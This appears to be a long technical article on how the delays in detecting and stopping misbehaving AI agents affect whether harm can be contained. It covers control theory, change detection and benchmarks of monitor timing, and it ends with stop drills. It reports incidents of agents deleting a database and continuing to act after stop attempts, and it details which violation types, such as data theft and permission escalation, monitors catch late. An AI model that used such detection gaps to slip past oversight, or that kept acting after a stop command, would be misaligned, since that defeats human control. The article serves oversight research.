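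Nobody has a general formula for the delay limit when several components grow at once. Middleton and Miller's upper bounds still hold, but the true limit may be lower. Ringh and colleagues therefore compute lower bounds on it, below which a stabilising controller is guaranteed to exist. A team designing a loop needs this guarantee more than an upper bound. The later paper *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) still describes the general problem as unsolved.

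None of this applies to harm that accumulates without compounding. If an agent sends ten wrong invoices an hour, the total grows steadily, but the errors do not cause more errors. The corresponding pole is at zero, and Middleton and Miller show that a weak enough correction then tolerates any delay. Likewise, the server loop's delay limit, π/(2k), can be as large as one likes if k is small. A team can often tell whether harm compounds by plotting its size over time. If it does, and the total delay exceeds 2.9 doubling times, adjusting the strength of an ordinary linear correction will not help. The team has to shorten the total delay, slow the spread, or give up correcting and stop the agents.

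### Decisions based on old information

The third setting drops the assumption of linearity. At each step of a Markov decision process, a decision-maker picks an action, the system's state changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the decision-maker receives a reward or penalty. The rule for picking actions is called a policy. The response need not be proportional to the action, so the model can represent a choice such as "pause the agent or let it continue".

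*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) considers observation delay, where news of the state arrives late, and action delay, where a decision takes effect at a later step. These correspond to D and I. The paper shows that a process with delays reduces to one without delays that differs only in having more states. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) explains that, for constant delays, the enlarged state consists of the last observed state and the most recent actions. The number of actions is the observation delay plus the action delay, so splitting the same total differently leads to the same enlarged problem.

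The enlarged problem is harder to solve because each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of possible actions. With ten possible actions, a total delay of five steps multiplies the number of states by 100,000. Liotet also proves that a longer delay lowers the best reward any policy can achieve, so shortening the total delay is worthwhile even when the system is not at risk of instability.

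*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) extends the result to tasks of any length and to teams of decision-makers that each see only part of the state. The argument compares what a decision-maker knows when it issues the command that takes effect at a given step. If observations arrive three steps late and commands take two steps to work, the command that takes effect at step 10 has to be issued at step 8, when the latest available observation is from step 5. If observations instead arrive two steps late and commands take three steps to work, the command has to be issued at step 7, when the latest available observation is again from step 5.

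In both cases the decision-maker also remembers its earlier commands, including those still waiting to take effect, so it knows every command that will have taken effect by step 9. Because it has the same information in both cases, it can use the same policies. Each policy gives the same probabilities for everything that follows in either case, so the best achievable result is also the same.

This argument depends on the policy using its memory. The server program in the first example of overshoot ordered 40 more servers before its previous order had shown up in its readings. A policy that kept track of pending orders would have waited.

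Sintes and colleagues state what else they assume:

- Commands take effect in the order in which the decision-maker issued them, and the same commands are available in every state. An emergency stop that overtakes waiting commands breaks this assumption, which is one reason the two delays differ in practice.
- Pending commands do not leak. If another agent could read the queue, it would know something about the future under action delay that it could not know under observation delay.
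- Both cases start from the same information. Under action delay, the decision-maker must be able to fill the queue before the first step.

The delays are also constant and last a whole number of steps. Random delays could change the order of commands.

The assumption about the start is the most restrictive. Sintes and colleagues trained pairs of agents to walk to assigned squares on a seven-by-seven grid, with a penalty of one point for each step and a reward of ten points for arriving. One agent in each pair had a delay of three steps. The pairs scored −1 on average with observation delay, and the same with action delay and a prepared queue. With action delay and an empty queue, they scored −4, because the delayed agent stood still for the first three steps. During those steps, a decision-maker with late observations can act on a guess, while one with slow commands cannot affect anything.

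Sintes and colleagues also found that a good policy is harder to learn under action delay than under observation delay, even though an equally good one exists. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates that estimate after every reward. With a three-step action delay, each reward results from the command issued three steps earlier, but standard Q-learning credits it to the current command. When they held each record back until its command had taken effect, learning was as fast as under observation delay. People who adjust a monitoring rule from logs can make the same mistake, for instance by crediting a drop in errors to the latest instruction when an earlier one caused it.

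The repair is incomplete for SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions it actually takes. The policy has changed by the time a command takes effect, so the update mixes old decisions with new estimates.

In one experiment the disadvantage was reversed, and the pairs with action delay learned the better policy. Sintes and colleagues let the two agents on the grid block each other's way and gave each a shortened memory containing only its own last observation and recent commands. Because the state now also depended on what the other agent was doing, this memory did not contain enough information to predict it, and the equivalence did not apply. Sintes and colleagues expect that either kind of delay could lead to the better policy in other tasks of this kind.

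The equivalence can still be useful when it holds only approximately. In a simulation of two-legged robots carrying a package together, Sintes and colleagues trained policies under observation delay. The policies lost little performance when run under action delay without further training. Performance fell under both kinds of delay as the delay grew.

### Correcting language-model agents too strongly and too late

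*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies the theory to groups of language-model agents that exchange claims while a verifier checks them. The verifier needs time to read a claim, find evidence and reply, and the other agents keep using the claim in the meantime.

In Itkin's model, each agent's belief is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth. In every round the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and some of those neighbours have verified evidence and always hold the true value. The verifier also pushes each agent back by a fraction β of the error it had d rounds earlier. With some algebra, Itkin splits the whole network into independent equations of the form

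e(t+1) = a · e(t) − β · e(t−d)

where e is the error and a is the share of it that would remain after one round without the verifier. The delay d combines the time to detect an error and the time to return a correction. When a is close to 1, the agents barely correct themselves, and the errors die out only if

β < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

The limit is the value of β at which an oscillation neither grows nor fades. Setting a = 1 and substituting e(t) = zᵗ gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + β = 0. At the limit, z lies on the unit circle at an angle θ, and the equation holds only if θ = π/(2d + 1) and β = 2 sin(θ/2).

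| Delay d, in rounds | Limit on correction strength β | Length of one oscillation at the limit, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 |

The server program that acted on one-minute-old readings is the case d = 1 with β = 1. This is exactly at the limit, so its count repeated every six minutes without settling or getting worse. Correcting half the gap put it well inside the limit. For long delays, the formula comes close to the continuous loop's limit of π/(2k) if you add half a round to the delay, because each correction stays in force for a whole round.

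Strong, delayed correction makes the error oscillate because the verifier keeps correcting an error that has already disappeared. For example, when d = 2 and β = 1, the verifier tries to remove the full error it sees. If the error has been 1 for three rounds, the first correction brings it to 0. The verifier still has two old readings of 1 to act on, so it pushes the error to −1 and then to −2. It reverses direction only after it sees the negative values, and then it overshoots again. The errors run 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, and the swings keep growing. With β = 0.5, the error would settle to 0.

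For d = 2, the limit on β is higher for agents that correct themselves. It rises from 0.618 when a is close to 1 to 0.78 when a is 0.5, and to 1 when a is 0. For d = 1, the limit is 1 throughout this range of a.

Weak correction leaves a larger error if something keeps pulling the agents away from the truth. Suppose a faulty agent adds one unit of error in each round. The others then settle at an error of 1/β, where each correction cancels the addition. The delay affects this error only through β, because a longer delay lowers the largest β at which the group remains stable. With a delay of one round, the error can come close to one unit while the group remains stable. With five rounds, it cannot fall below 3.5 units without making the group unstable.

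Itkin also shows that delays cannot always be added. In a variant of the model where the agents' messages to each other are delayed as well, Itkin fixes the strength of the agents' mutual influence at 0.1 and that of the verifier at 0.784. The errors die out if messages and verification are both one round late, but grow if messages are instant and verification is two rounds late, although the delays add up to two in both cases. These delays are on separate paths that act on the agents in parallel, whereas D and I can be added because the same correction passes through both in sequence.

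In one of three tests of the model, Itkin simulated ten agents with a verifier whose correction levelled off for large errors. Oscillation began at 1.017 times the predicted strength for delays of one, two and three rounds. Itkin tried strengths about 3% of the limit apart, so the test could not have shown a closer match. The simulation confirms the algebra for a mildly nonlinear system, but it contained no language models.

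The second experiment used six language models on eight questions with numerical answers. A program computed a correction for each agent equal to half of that agent's earlier error, and the prompt included an instruction to follow it. The limit on correction strength is 2 when the error is current and 0.285 when it is five rounds old, so a strength of 0.5 should be stable in the first case and unstable in the second. In five of the models, 96 to 100% of the runs with the old error swung to both sides of the true value, compared with 0 to 4% of the runs with the current error. For the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, the figures were 58% and 0%. In Qwen3.6-35B, the error varied nearly five times as much with the five-round delay.

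These results show that language models can pass on a delayed correction accurately enough to reproduce the predicted overshoot, but not that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way, because the program imposed the correction rule and supplied the true answer. The runs also lasted only 22 rounds, too short to tell a lasting oscillation from one that would fade. Itkin later corrected the delay labels in the original data, which were one too high, and withdrew a claim that only weak, fast correction was stable. Strong correction with no delay is also stable, as predicted in the table.

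The third experiment was closer to actual use, but its results were inconclusive. Itkin gave three agents 400 factual questions, along with four fixed wrong answers from supposed peers. A verifier, another copy of the same language model, saw a short passage of evidence and commented either at once or five rounds late. Itkin tested whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more with the late verifier. The agents often declined to answer, and the fluctuation could have risen or fallen depending on how those missing answers are filled in. The share of correct answers was 1.5 percentage points higher with the late verifier on one set of questions and 1.0 points higher on the other, but both differences could be due to chance.

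Factual answers might not swing as numbers do, because a correction can push a high estimate too low but cannot make a right answer more than right. Itkin shows that this does not fully protect them, because if something keeps introducing errors, a delayed correction can make those errors come and go in a regular cycle even when the error never falls below zero.

### How far the theory reaches

Other researchers have put language models on the controlling side of the loop. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse an AI agent that adjusts the controller of a physical system. They add up the time the agent spends on sensing, reasoning, calling tools and switching between strategies, and treat the result as one total delay. Stability then works like a budget. The system has a natural rate γ at which disturbances die out, and a total delay of τ uses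 up βτ of it, where β now measures sensitivity to delay. Whatever remains limits how often the agent may switch strategies. If each switch can enlarge a disturbance by a factor ν, the average time between switches must exceed

ln ν / (γ − βτ)

A slower agent therefore has to switch less often. In a simulation without delay, this condition required 1.30 seconds between switches, but the system actually became unstable at about 1.2 seconds.

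The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. Some of the delays that Eslami and Yu add lie on different paths, so the total gives a cautious bound rather than an exact equivalence like the one for the server loop. Eslami and Yu also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to determine for a language model, and their simulations used small systems of equations instead of a language model.

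Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the wider field and translate the weaknesses of language models into familiar engineering problems. They treat slow inference as delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a hallucination as a bounded disturbance. Stability proofs usually require errors to be bounded and a small change in the input to cause only a limited change in the output. Du and Chan point out that language models guarantee neither, which makes it doubtful that a hallucination can be treated as a bounded disturbance. They name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem and recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast, proven controller.

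The same difficulty applies in the runtime control of AI agents, where the language model is usually the thing being controlled. An instruction to an agent is rarely a quantity that a supervisor can halve. Yue's messages to OpenClaw had no visible effect, while ending the process stopped everything at once. Neither response is linear, so a formula that includes a correction strength is of little use there. The formulas fit better when an agent's output is a number, such as a budget, a request rate or a server count, and the supervisor can choose how much to adjust it.

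The formulas need the total delay, but a reported delay may cover only part of it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes reporting an agent system's "control lag", the number of steps between the detection of an anomaly and the arrival of a corrective signal at the model. This lag covers part of I and none of D. Two systems with the same control lag can therefore differ in stability if one detects anomalies later, or if its corrections take longer to work after reaching the model.

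For a numerical output, a team can check the linear prediction on a copy of its system. The team introduces a known error, applies a small correction, and measures how the agent responds. If a correction twice as large produces about twice the response, the formulas give a reasonable first estimate of the tolerable total delay. The team can then run two tests, adding artificial delay before the supervisor sees the reading in one and after it issues the command in the other, and record the delay at which oscillation begins in each. If the two thresholds differ clearly, the system breaks one of the conditions for adding D and I.

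## Measuring how late the monitor is

In the standard theory, cutting a minute from the monitoring delay (D) helps as much as cutting a minute from the intervention delay (I). How much a team can cut from D depends on why the monitor is late. If the monitor hasn't received anything suspicious yet, it needs better evidence. If the decisive record is already waiting in its queue, it needs more capacity.

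### Four parts of the monitoring delay

| Part | Starts | Ends | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for evidence | At onset | At the step that completes the evidence for an alarm | More informative records, or a lower alarm threshold |
| Logging | When that step happens | When the monitor can read its record | Writing records at once instead of in batches |
| Waiting in the monitor's queue | When the record is readable | When the monitor starts on it | More monitors, or less work per record |
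| Computation | When the monitor starts | At its verdict | Faster hardware, a smaller model, a shorter prompt |

Sending the alarm usually adds very little to D. Unless a backlog forms, logging, queueing and computation add to D only for the record that triggers the alarm, because the monitor handles earlier records while the agent is still working.

To measure each part of the monitor's delay, a team can plant a fault in a copy of its system, so that it knows when the fault began. The agent's program records the time of each step, the log records when the entry becomes readable, and the monitor records when it starts and when it reaches a verdict. The differences between successive times give the logging, queueing and computation times. The machines need synchronised clocks, because a two-second discrepancy would hide a half-second delay.

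To measure the wait for evidence, the team replays the recorded run to the monitor one step at a time, giving it as long as it needs on each step, and notes the step at which it raises the alarm. Suppose the agent takes a step every ten seconds, the fault begins at step 40, and the monitor raises the alarm on reading step 46. The wait for evidence is then 60 seconds. If logging took another two seconds, the queue five and computation one, D is 68 seconds. Faster hardware cannot shorten the 60-second wait, because the agent has to produce the evidence first. A language-model monitor may raise the alarm at a different step on each replay, so the team should repeat the test.

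The monitor's computation is often quick. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when monitors raise alarms, reports that a language-model judge took 180 to 890 milliseconds per step, depending on the prompt and how many earlier steps it read. The judge was slower and slightly worse at timing its alarms when it read the whole history instead of the last five steps.

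The queue can be much longer. If an agent writes a record every two seconds and its only monitor needs three seconds for each, the monitor falls another second behind with every record, and after 100 records it is 100 seconds late. A monitor that keeps up on average still builds a queue when records come in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random processing times, the average wait is one processing time if the monitor is busy half the time, and nine if it is busy 90% of the time. Here faster hardware helps a great deal. (People who review the alarms have a queue of their own, which belongs to I.)

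Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* how a monitor can fall behind a live stream. They gave language models 34 tasks that required reading a running application's logs and identifying a fault, such as a memory leak. At first, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reasoned so long about unrelated oddities that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy was below 10%. The researchers then told it to consider only resource problems and to keep its reasoning short.

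| Version of the monitor | Tasks solved, of 34 | Log events seen before answering | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 100% | 8,452 |
| May answer after each chunk of logs | 16 | 59% | 6,641 |
| Also skips chunks that look unimportant | 9 | 66% | 3,686 |
| Asynchronous: reads new logs while reasoning | 19 | 55% | 3,837 |

The asynchronous version runs several strands of the same model at once, so it can read new lines before the current reasoning ends. It needed about as few passes as the version that skips chunks and solved twice as many tasks. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the asynchronous version answered after 45% of the events instead of 61% and solved 14 tasks instead of 15. Differences of one or two tasks in 34 could be chance, but the reduction in passes is large for both models. The share of events seen is not D, because it is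 counted from the start of the log rather than from the onset of the fault. The faults were in ordinary software, so the test measures how well a monitor keeps up, not how well it recognises a misbehaving agent.

### The shortest possible wait for evidence

Statisticians have studied the wait for evidence since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection. Observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another one afterwards, and a procedure has to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. The best-known procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it in a form that a monitor could apply after every step:

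1. Score the new observation x by its log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), where f₁(x) is its probability after the change and f₀(x) its probability before.
2. Add the score to a running total W. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose a monitor checks only whether each tool call touches a file outside the task's folder. In normal work 10% of calls do, and after onset 50% do. A call outside the folder scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and a call inside it scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. During normal work, one outside call lifts the total from zero to 1.61, and three inside calls bring it back to zero. After onset the total rises by about 0.5 per step on average.

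Negative totals must be set to zero because a long stretch of normal work would otherwise push the total far below zero, and later misbehaviour would take longer to raise it to the alarm level. The total must also be able to fall. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor that added up signs of "frustration" in a coding agent's work and fired when the score passed a fixed level. Once the score passed that level, it stayed there, and the monitor's triggers fired on 39 to 83% of actions in five runs. Modgil first attributed this to agents that never recovered from difficulty. According to a later correction, the score's built-in decay had never run, and none of the monitor's eight rules could lower the score.

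The threshold sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the change occurs at observation 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 observations later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would shorten the delay, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms during normal work, and K the average score per step after onset. K is the information gained per step, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A threshold of ln γ is high enough to keep false alarms at least γ steps apart on average. After onset the total has to climb to ln γ at a rate of K per step, which takes roughly

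average delay ≈ ln γ / K

| Information per step | One false alarm per 1,000 steps | One per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 14 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.05 nats | 138 steps | 276 steps |

In this table, making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, while having a tenth of the information makes it ten times as long. For a company whose agents take 100,000 steps a day, the stricter threshold reduces false alarms from 100 a day to one every ten days, but the monitor takes 14 more steps to detect a real problem. Whether that extra delay is acceptable depends on the irreversibility horizon (H).

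Whether a better procedure could be faster depends on how procedures are compared. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed a worst-case criterion. Among all procedures whose false alarms are at least γ steps apart on average, the best has the smallest average delay when both the moment of change and the observations before it are as unfavourable as possible. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero at the moment of change.

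Lorden proved that as γ grows, no procedure can do better than ln γ / K to first order, and that CUSUM attains this limit. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ. A team whose wait for evidence is already close to ln γ / K therefore has little to gain from refining its alarm rule. To shorten the wait, it needs records that provide more evidence per step, or it has to accept more false alarms.

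### Where agents depart from the theory

The classical results assume that the observations are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are known and fixed, and that the change lasts. An agent's behavior can violate all of these assumptions.

An agent's steps depend on each other. If it opens a forbidden folder and then reads ten files there, the reads add little evidence beyond the opening of the folder, but a simple CUSUM would count each one as fresh evidence. *Change, dependence, and discovery* gives conditions under which CUSUM remains optimal to first order for dependent data, provided the scores are calculated from the correct dependent model. That model is hard to write down for an agent. Normal behaviour also shifts as a coding agent moves from reading to editing to testing, and each shift can look like the onset of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour takes many forms,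 so f₁ can only be guessed.

The change also may not last. PocketOS lost its database through one call, which left no further evidence to add up. A single step can be enough to raise an alarm if it is unusual enough. A call that is a million times more likely after onset than in normal work scores 13.8 nats, which reaches even the stricter threshold at once. The formula matters more when each step of the misbehaviour looks nearly normal.

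Finally, the formula describes long streams with rare false alarms. Many agent runs would end before an average delay of 14 steps had passed.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared real detectors with the theoretical limit on detection delay. The detectors read 2,700 language-model answers, in which people had marked invented statements, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Itkin estimated that the 33 measurements available for each token carry 3.5 nats of information, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens the limit is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

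The fastest detector, a small neural network whose output fed a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens on average but caught only 24% of the onsets. One that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. These averages exclude missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate of one per 100 tokens was not strict, because the answers were about 120 tokens long and this rate amounts to nearly one false alarm per sound answer.

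Most of the gap comes from the score, because the network's output captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. That loss alone raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because these detections happen too quickly for the long-run formulas to apply. The standard correction for correlated observations does not fix this; it predicts about 126 tokens. Recalibrating the score could not help even in principle, and adding a measure of whether repeated answers agreed made no difference. For agents, too, the limit is best used to rule out impossible targets, and the actual delay has to be measured in tests.

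### Alarms within three steps of onset

Most safety benchmarks for agents measure whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, not when. Felicia and colleagues built theirs to measure the timing. Language models wrote its 9,429 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of coding agents at work, each 3 to 20 steps long. The trajectories are based on 127 incident patterns from the team's own experience, security databases and published AI failures. For each incident, the agent completes the task faithfully in one version and begins a violation at a step fixed in advance in another, so the onset is known.

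The main measure is the Early Intervention Rate, which is the share of rogue runs with an alarm in which the first alarm comes at the onset step or within the next three steps. An alarm before onset does not count as early intervention, because nothing is wrong yet. The monitor reads each proposed step before the agent executes it and cannot see later steps.

The main test consisted of 108 rogue and 108 clean runs from incident patterns that were not used to develop the monitors.

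| Monitor | Early Intervention Rate | Rogue runs with an alarm | Clean runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.89 | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| 847 pattern rules | 0.23 | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Pattern rules, with the judge for unclear steps | 0.40 | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| 23 behavioural constraints | 0.08 | 24.1% | 25.0% |

Picking a step at random gives 0.24, so the pattern rules timed their alarms no better than chance. They look for suspicious text, such as certain commands, which also appears in harmless steps. On average they fired five steps before onset. Stopping a run then would have prevented the violation, but the same rules would also have stopped 78% of the clean runs. The rules flagged 86% of rogue runs and the judge flagged 95%, so an ordinary measure of the share of rogue runs flagged would have rated them as close.

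The 0.24 is doubtful because the printed formula counts only the steps from onset to the end of the run, and would give about 0.5 or more for runs this short. A value that high would make the rules look worse, so the conclusion still holds.

Because the rate leaves out missed runs, withholding alarms in uncertain cases can increase it. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, the rate was 0.97, but the monitor missed 12% of the rogue runs. Multiplying the rate by the share of rogue runs with an alarm gives the share of all rogue runs caught early. That share was 85% for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and 20% for the pattern rules.

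The judge's timing varied with the type of violation. Its rate was 1.00 for destructive actions, hijacked computing resources and attacks through software dependencies. It was 0.89 for hidden backdoors, 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for gaining unauthorised permissions. Each type had only about 18 rogue runs, so the order among the harder types is uncertain. Still, copying data or changing a permission plausibly looks more like routine work than deleting a database does.

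The three-step window is also the same for all harms. Sending data to an outside party has an H near zero, so an alarm one step late can't prevent the theft, but the measure still counts it as early. A team adapting the measure should replace the three steps with its own estimate of H for each type of action, minus the time needed to intervene.

The judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, built from the patterns that had guided the monitors' development. Its Early Intervention Rate there was 0.59. It raised an alarm in 62% of the rogue runs and 36% of the clean ones, and only 34% of its detections came at the onset step or the one after. Felicia and colleagues say the clean runs were unusually hard for the judge, which could explain its false alarms but not the rogue runs it missed. The 0.89 is therefore better read as favourable than typical.

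Generated runs are also tidier than production logs and much shorter than many real tasks. On the larger set, the judge's rate fell from 0.71 for runs of up to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 or more. Misbehaviour is probably far rarer in practice too. At the benchmark's rate of 8.1% rogue runs, about 60% of the judge's alarms would be real, but if one run in 1,000 were rogue, only about one alarm in 60 would be.

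### Telling that a run will fail before it ends

Real runs are harder to score for timing because nobody planted the fault. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how early a monitor can tell that a run will fail its task. This is partly forecasting, and failing a task is not the same as misbehaving, but the runs come from agents that really attempted the tasks.

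The live track of the benchmark uses 376 software-repair runs from SWE-Gym and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. Each method scores a run using its first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The benchmark measures the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues set 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning.

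| Runs and method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, all features | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Gym, length only | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| SWE-Gym, one measurement from the run itself | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| tau-bench, all features | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| tau-bench, length only | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| tau-bench, one measurement from the run itself | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

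The length-only rows suggest that run length explains why a monitor appears to recognise failing software repairs after a quarter of the run. Failed runs in SWE-Gym tend to be shorter, and the number of steps in the first quarter reveals the total length, since a quarter of a 40-step run has 10 steps and a quarter of an 80-step run has 20. A live monitor cannot use this, because the quarter point is not known until the run ends. Zhao and colleagues caution that a good score at 25% is not an alarm in clock time.

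They also tested whether the structure of a run, meaning which steps use the results of which earlier ones, helps predict failure beyond what the run's length predicts. At 25% of a SWE-Gym run, structure seemed to add 0.10 when they assumed a straight-line relation between length and failure. When they allowed a curved relation, the gain shrank to 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020. They chose the curved version after seeing the first results, so they treat the comparison as exploratory.

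In tau-bench, a run's length is a weak predictor of failure, and no method reached a score of 0.70 even with the finished run. Adding structure raised the score by about 0.045, but only once the run was complete. The gap between the two collections therefore seems to come largely from how well length predicts failure in each, and a monitor's score on one kind of task does not reliably predict its score on another.

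The method in the rows with one measurement is the closest to live use because it needs neither other runs nor knowledge of their outcomes. It tracks how far back in the run each step's inputs come from. Early in a SWE-Gym run, it did worse than guessing. However, its scores, like those of the other methods, come from runs cut off at a fraction of their final length.

### When people disagree about the onset

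Every figure for D depends on someone's choice of onset. Modgil gave three annotators the same written instructions and asked each to mark, working alone, where a person should have stepped in during a 56-action run in which a coding agent struggled with a bug and eventually fixed it. The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two.

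Modgil measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha for where to step in was 0.047, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests as a tentative minimum. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. Three people and one run are too few to show how much annotators disagree in general. The run also had no obvious violation, so the annotators were judging when an agent needs help, which is a vaguer question than when it exceeds its authority.

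Other studies fit that reading. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask first, request something or refuse. Alpha was 0.543 for whether the agent should act and 0.437 for the choice among all four, so the annotators agreed more on whether it should act than on what it should do instead. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an independent annotator's decisions to intervene matched those of a rule-based overseer almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (a similar scale for two raters) of 0.90. Felicia and colleagues report 0.82 for the onset step in their generated runs, where the annotators were among the authors and each rogue run contained a planted violation. People seem to agree well when a rule or a planted fault defines the onset, and much less when they have to judge a struggling agent.

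Language models can label far more runs, but studies still differ on the point from which to measure delay. In *PASTABench* (2026), GPT-4o marks the first clear sign of risk and the moment of irreversible harm, and an intervention is on time if it falls between them. In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), GPT-5.5 is given the rest of the run and marks the steps where intervening would have made success more likely. Such a step can be far from the first warning sign, so delays measured from the two are not comparable. Models are also unreliable at finding the decisive mistake. On 126 failed runs in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the complete record and picked the same step as human annotators in 45% of cases. Newer models scored between 45 and 50%.

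A team can reduce the problem by writing down what counts as onset before anyone looks at the runs and having at least two people label each run separately. Planted faults are still the best way to measure D, provided they resemble the faults the team expects.

Disagreement about onset can change which delay looks larger, but it doesn't affect whether a stop came in time, because D and H both start at onset. Suppose the alarm comes at minute 20 and the harm stops at minute 24, so that I is four minutes. An annotator who puts the onset at minute 18 gets a D of two minutes and would blame the slow stop, while one who puts it at minute 8 gets a D of twelve minutes and would blame the monitor. Before spending money to speed up the monitor or the stop, the team should calculate D from the earliest and latest plausible onsets and check whether the same delay is larger in both cases.

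## Measuring how long it takes to stop an agent

The intervention delay (I) is easier to measure than the monitoring delay (D), because nobody has to judge when the misbehaviour began. A team can raise a test alarm and time how long the agent takes to stop, although it is difficult to know when the agent has really stopped.

### From the alarm to the last effect

Four things have to happen in turn:

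1. The alarm reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent. This takes until that person opens it, not just until the monitor sends it.
2. That person decides what to do.
3. The command reaches everything that acts for the agent. This includes the time to find the right control.
4. Effects already under way come to an end.

A log records exactly when someone sends a stop command, but timing should continue past that point because the command may not work. In 42 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an attempt to stop or override an agent, or to hand over to a person, did not restore human control. In 17 of these, the agent was working largely on its own. At an Australian telecommunications company, for example, an incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping the bot did not recall the technicians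 who had already left.

When a driver takes over from an assistance system, the danger can peak after the system has switched off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied takeovers on real roads, including 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off. For these cases they compared the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if they kept their current speeds. In 78.5% of them, its lowest value in the five seconds after the switch-off was below its lowest value in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A measurement that ended at the switch-off would therefore have missed the most dangerous moment in most of these cases. The results don't show that switching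 off made matters worse, because the gap was already closing.

### A stop drill

A team can measure the whole delay with a stop drill on a copy of its system:

1. Start the agent on a task that uses everything it would use in production, including a subagent (a helper agent that it starts itself), a scheduled job and a tool call lasting several minutes.
2. Have each of these write harmless, numbered marks to the systems it can affect, such as rows in a test table.
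3. Raise an alarm without warning the people on duty.
4. Record when someone opens the alarm, when they decide and when they send the command. The decision leaves no trace of its own, so ask the person to type a word when they have made up their mind.
5. Keep watching the receiving systems. I ends when the last mark arrives.

The results might look like this:

| Minutes after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
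| 4 | The engineer on call opens the alarm |
| 6.5 | The engineer decides to stop the agent |
| 7 | The engineer sends the stop command and disables the agent's account |
| 7.1 | The main process ends |
| 9 | The subagent writes its last mark |
| 22 and 37 | A scheduled job writes further marks |
| 43 | The job's access token expires |
| 52 | The job tries again and the service refuses it |

The command went out after seven minutes, but the intervention delay, I, was 37 minutes. Opening the alarm at once would not have helped, because the stop command never reached the scheduled job, which ended only when its token expired. The team would also have missed the problem if it had stopped watching after ten minutes. A drill has to run at least as long as the longest token lifetime and the longest gap between scheduled jobs.

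A team can automate the technical part of the drill and run it dozens of times with little effort. The human part takes more staff time, so the team will have fewer measurements of it and should spread them over nights and weekends. For each part, the team should compare a high percentile of the measured times with the irreversibility horizon (H).

### How closely people follow an agent's work

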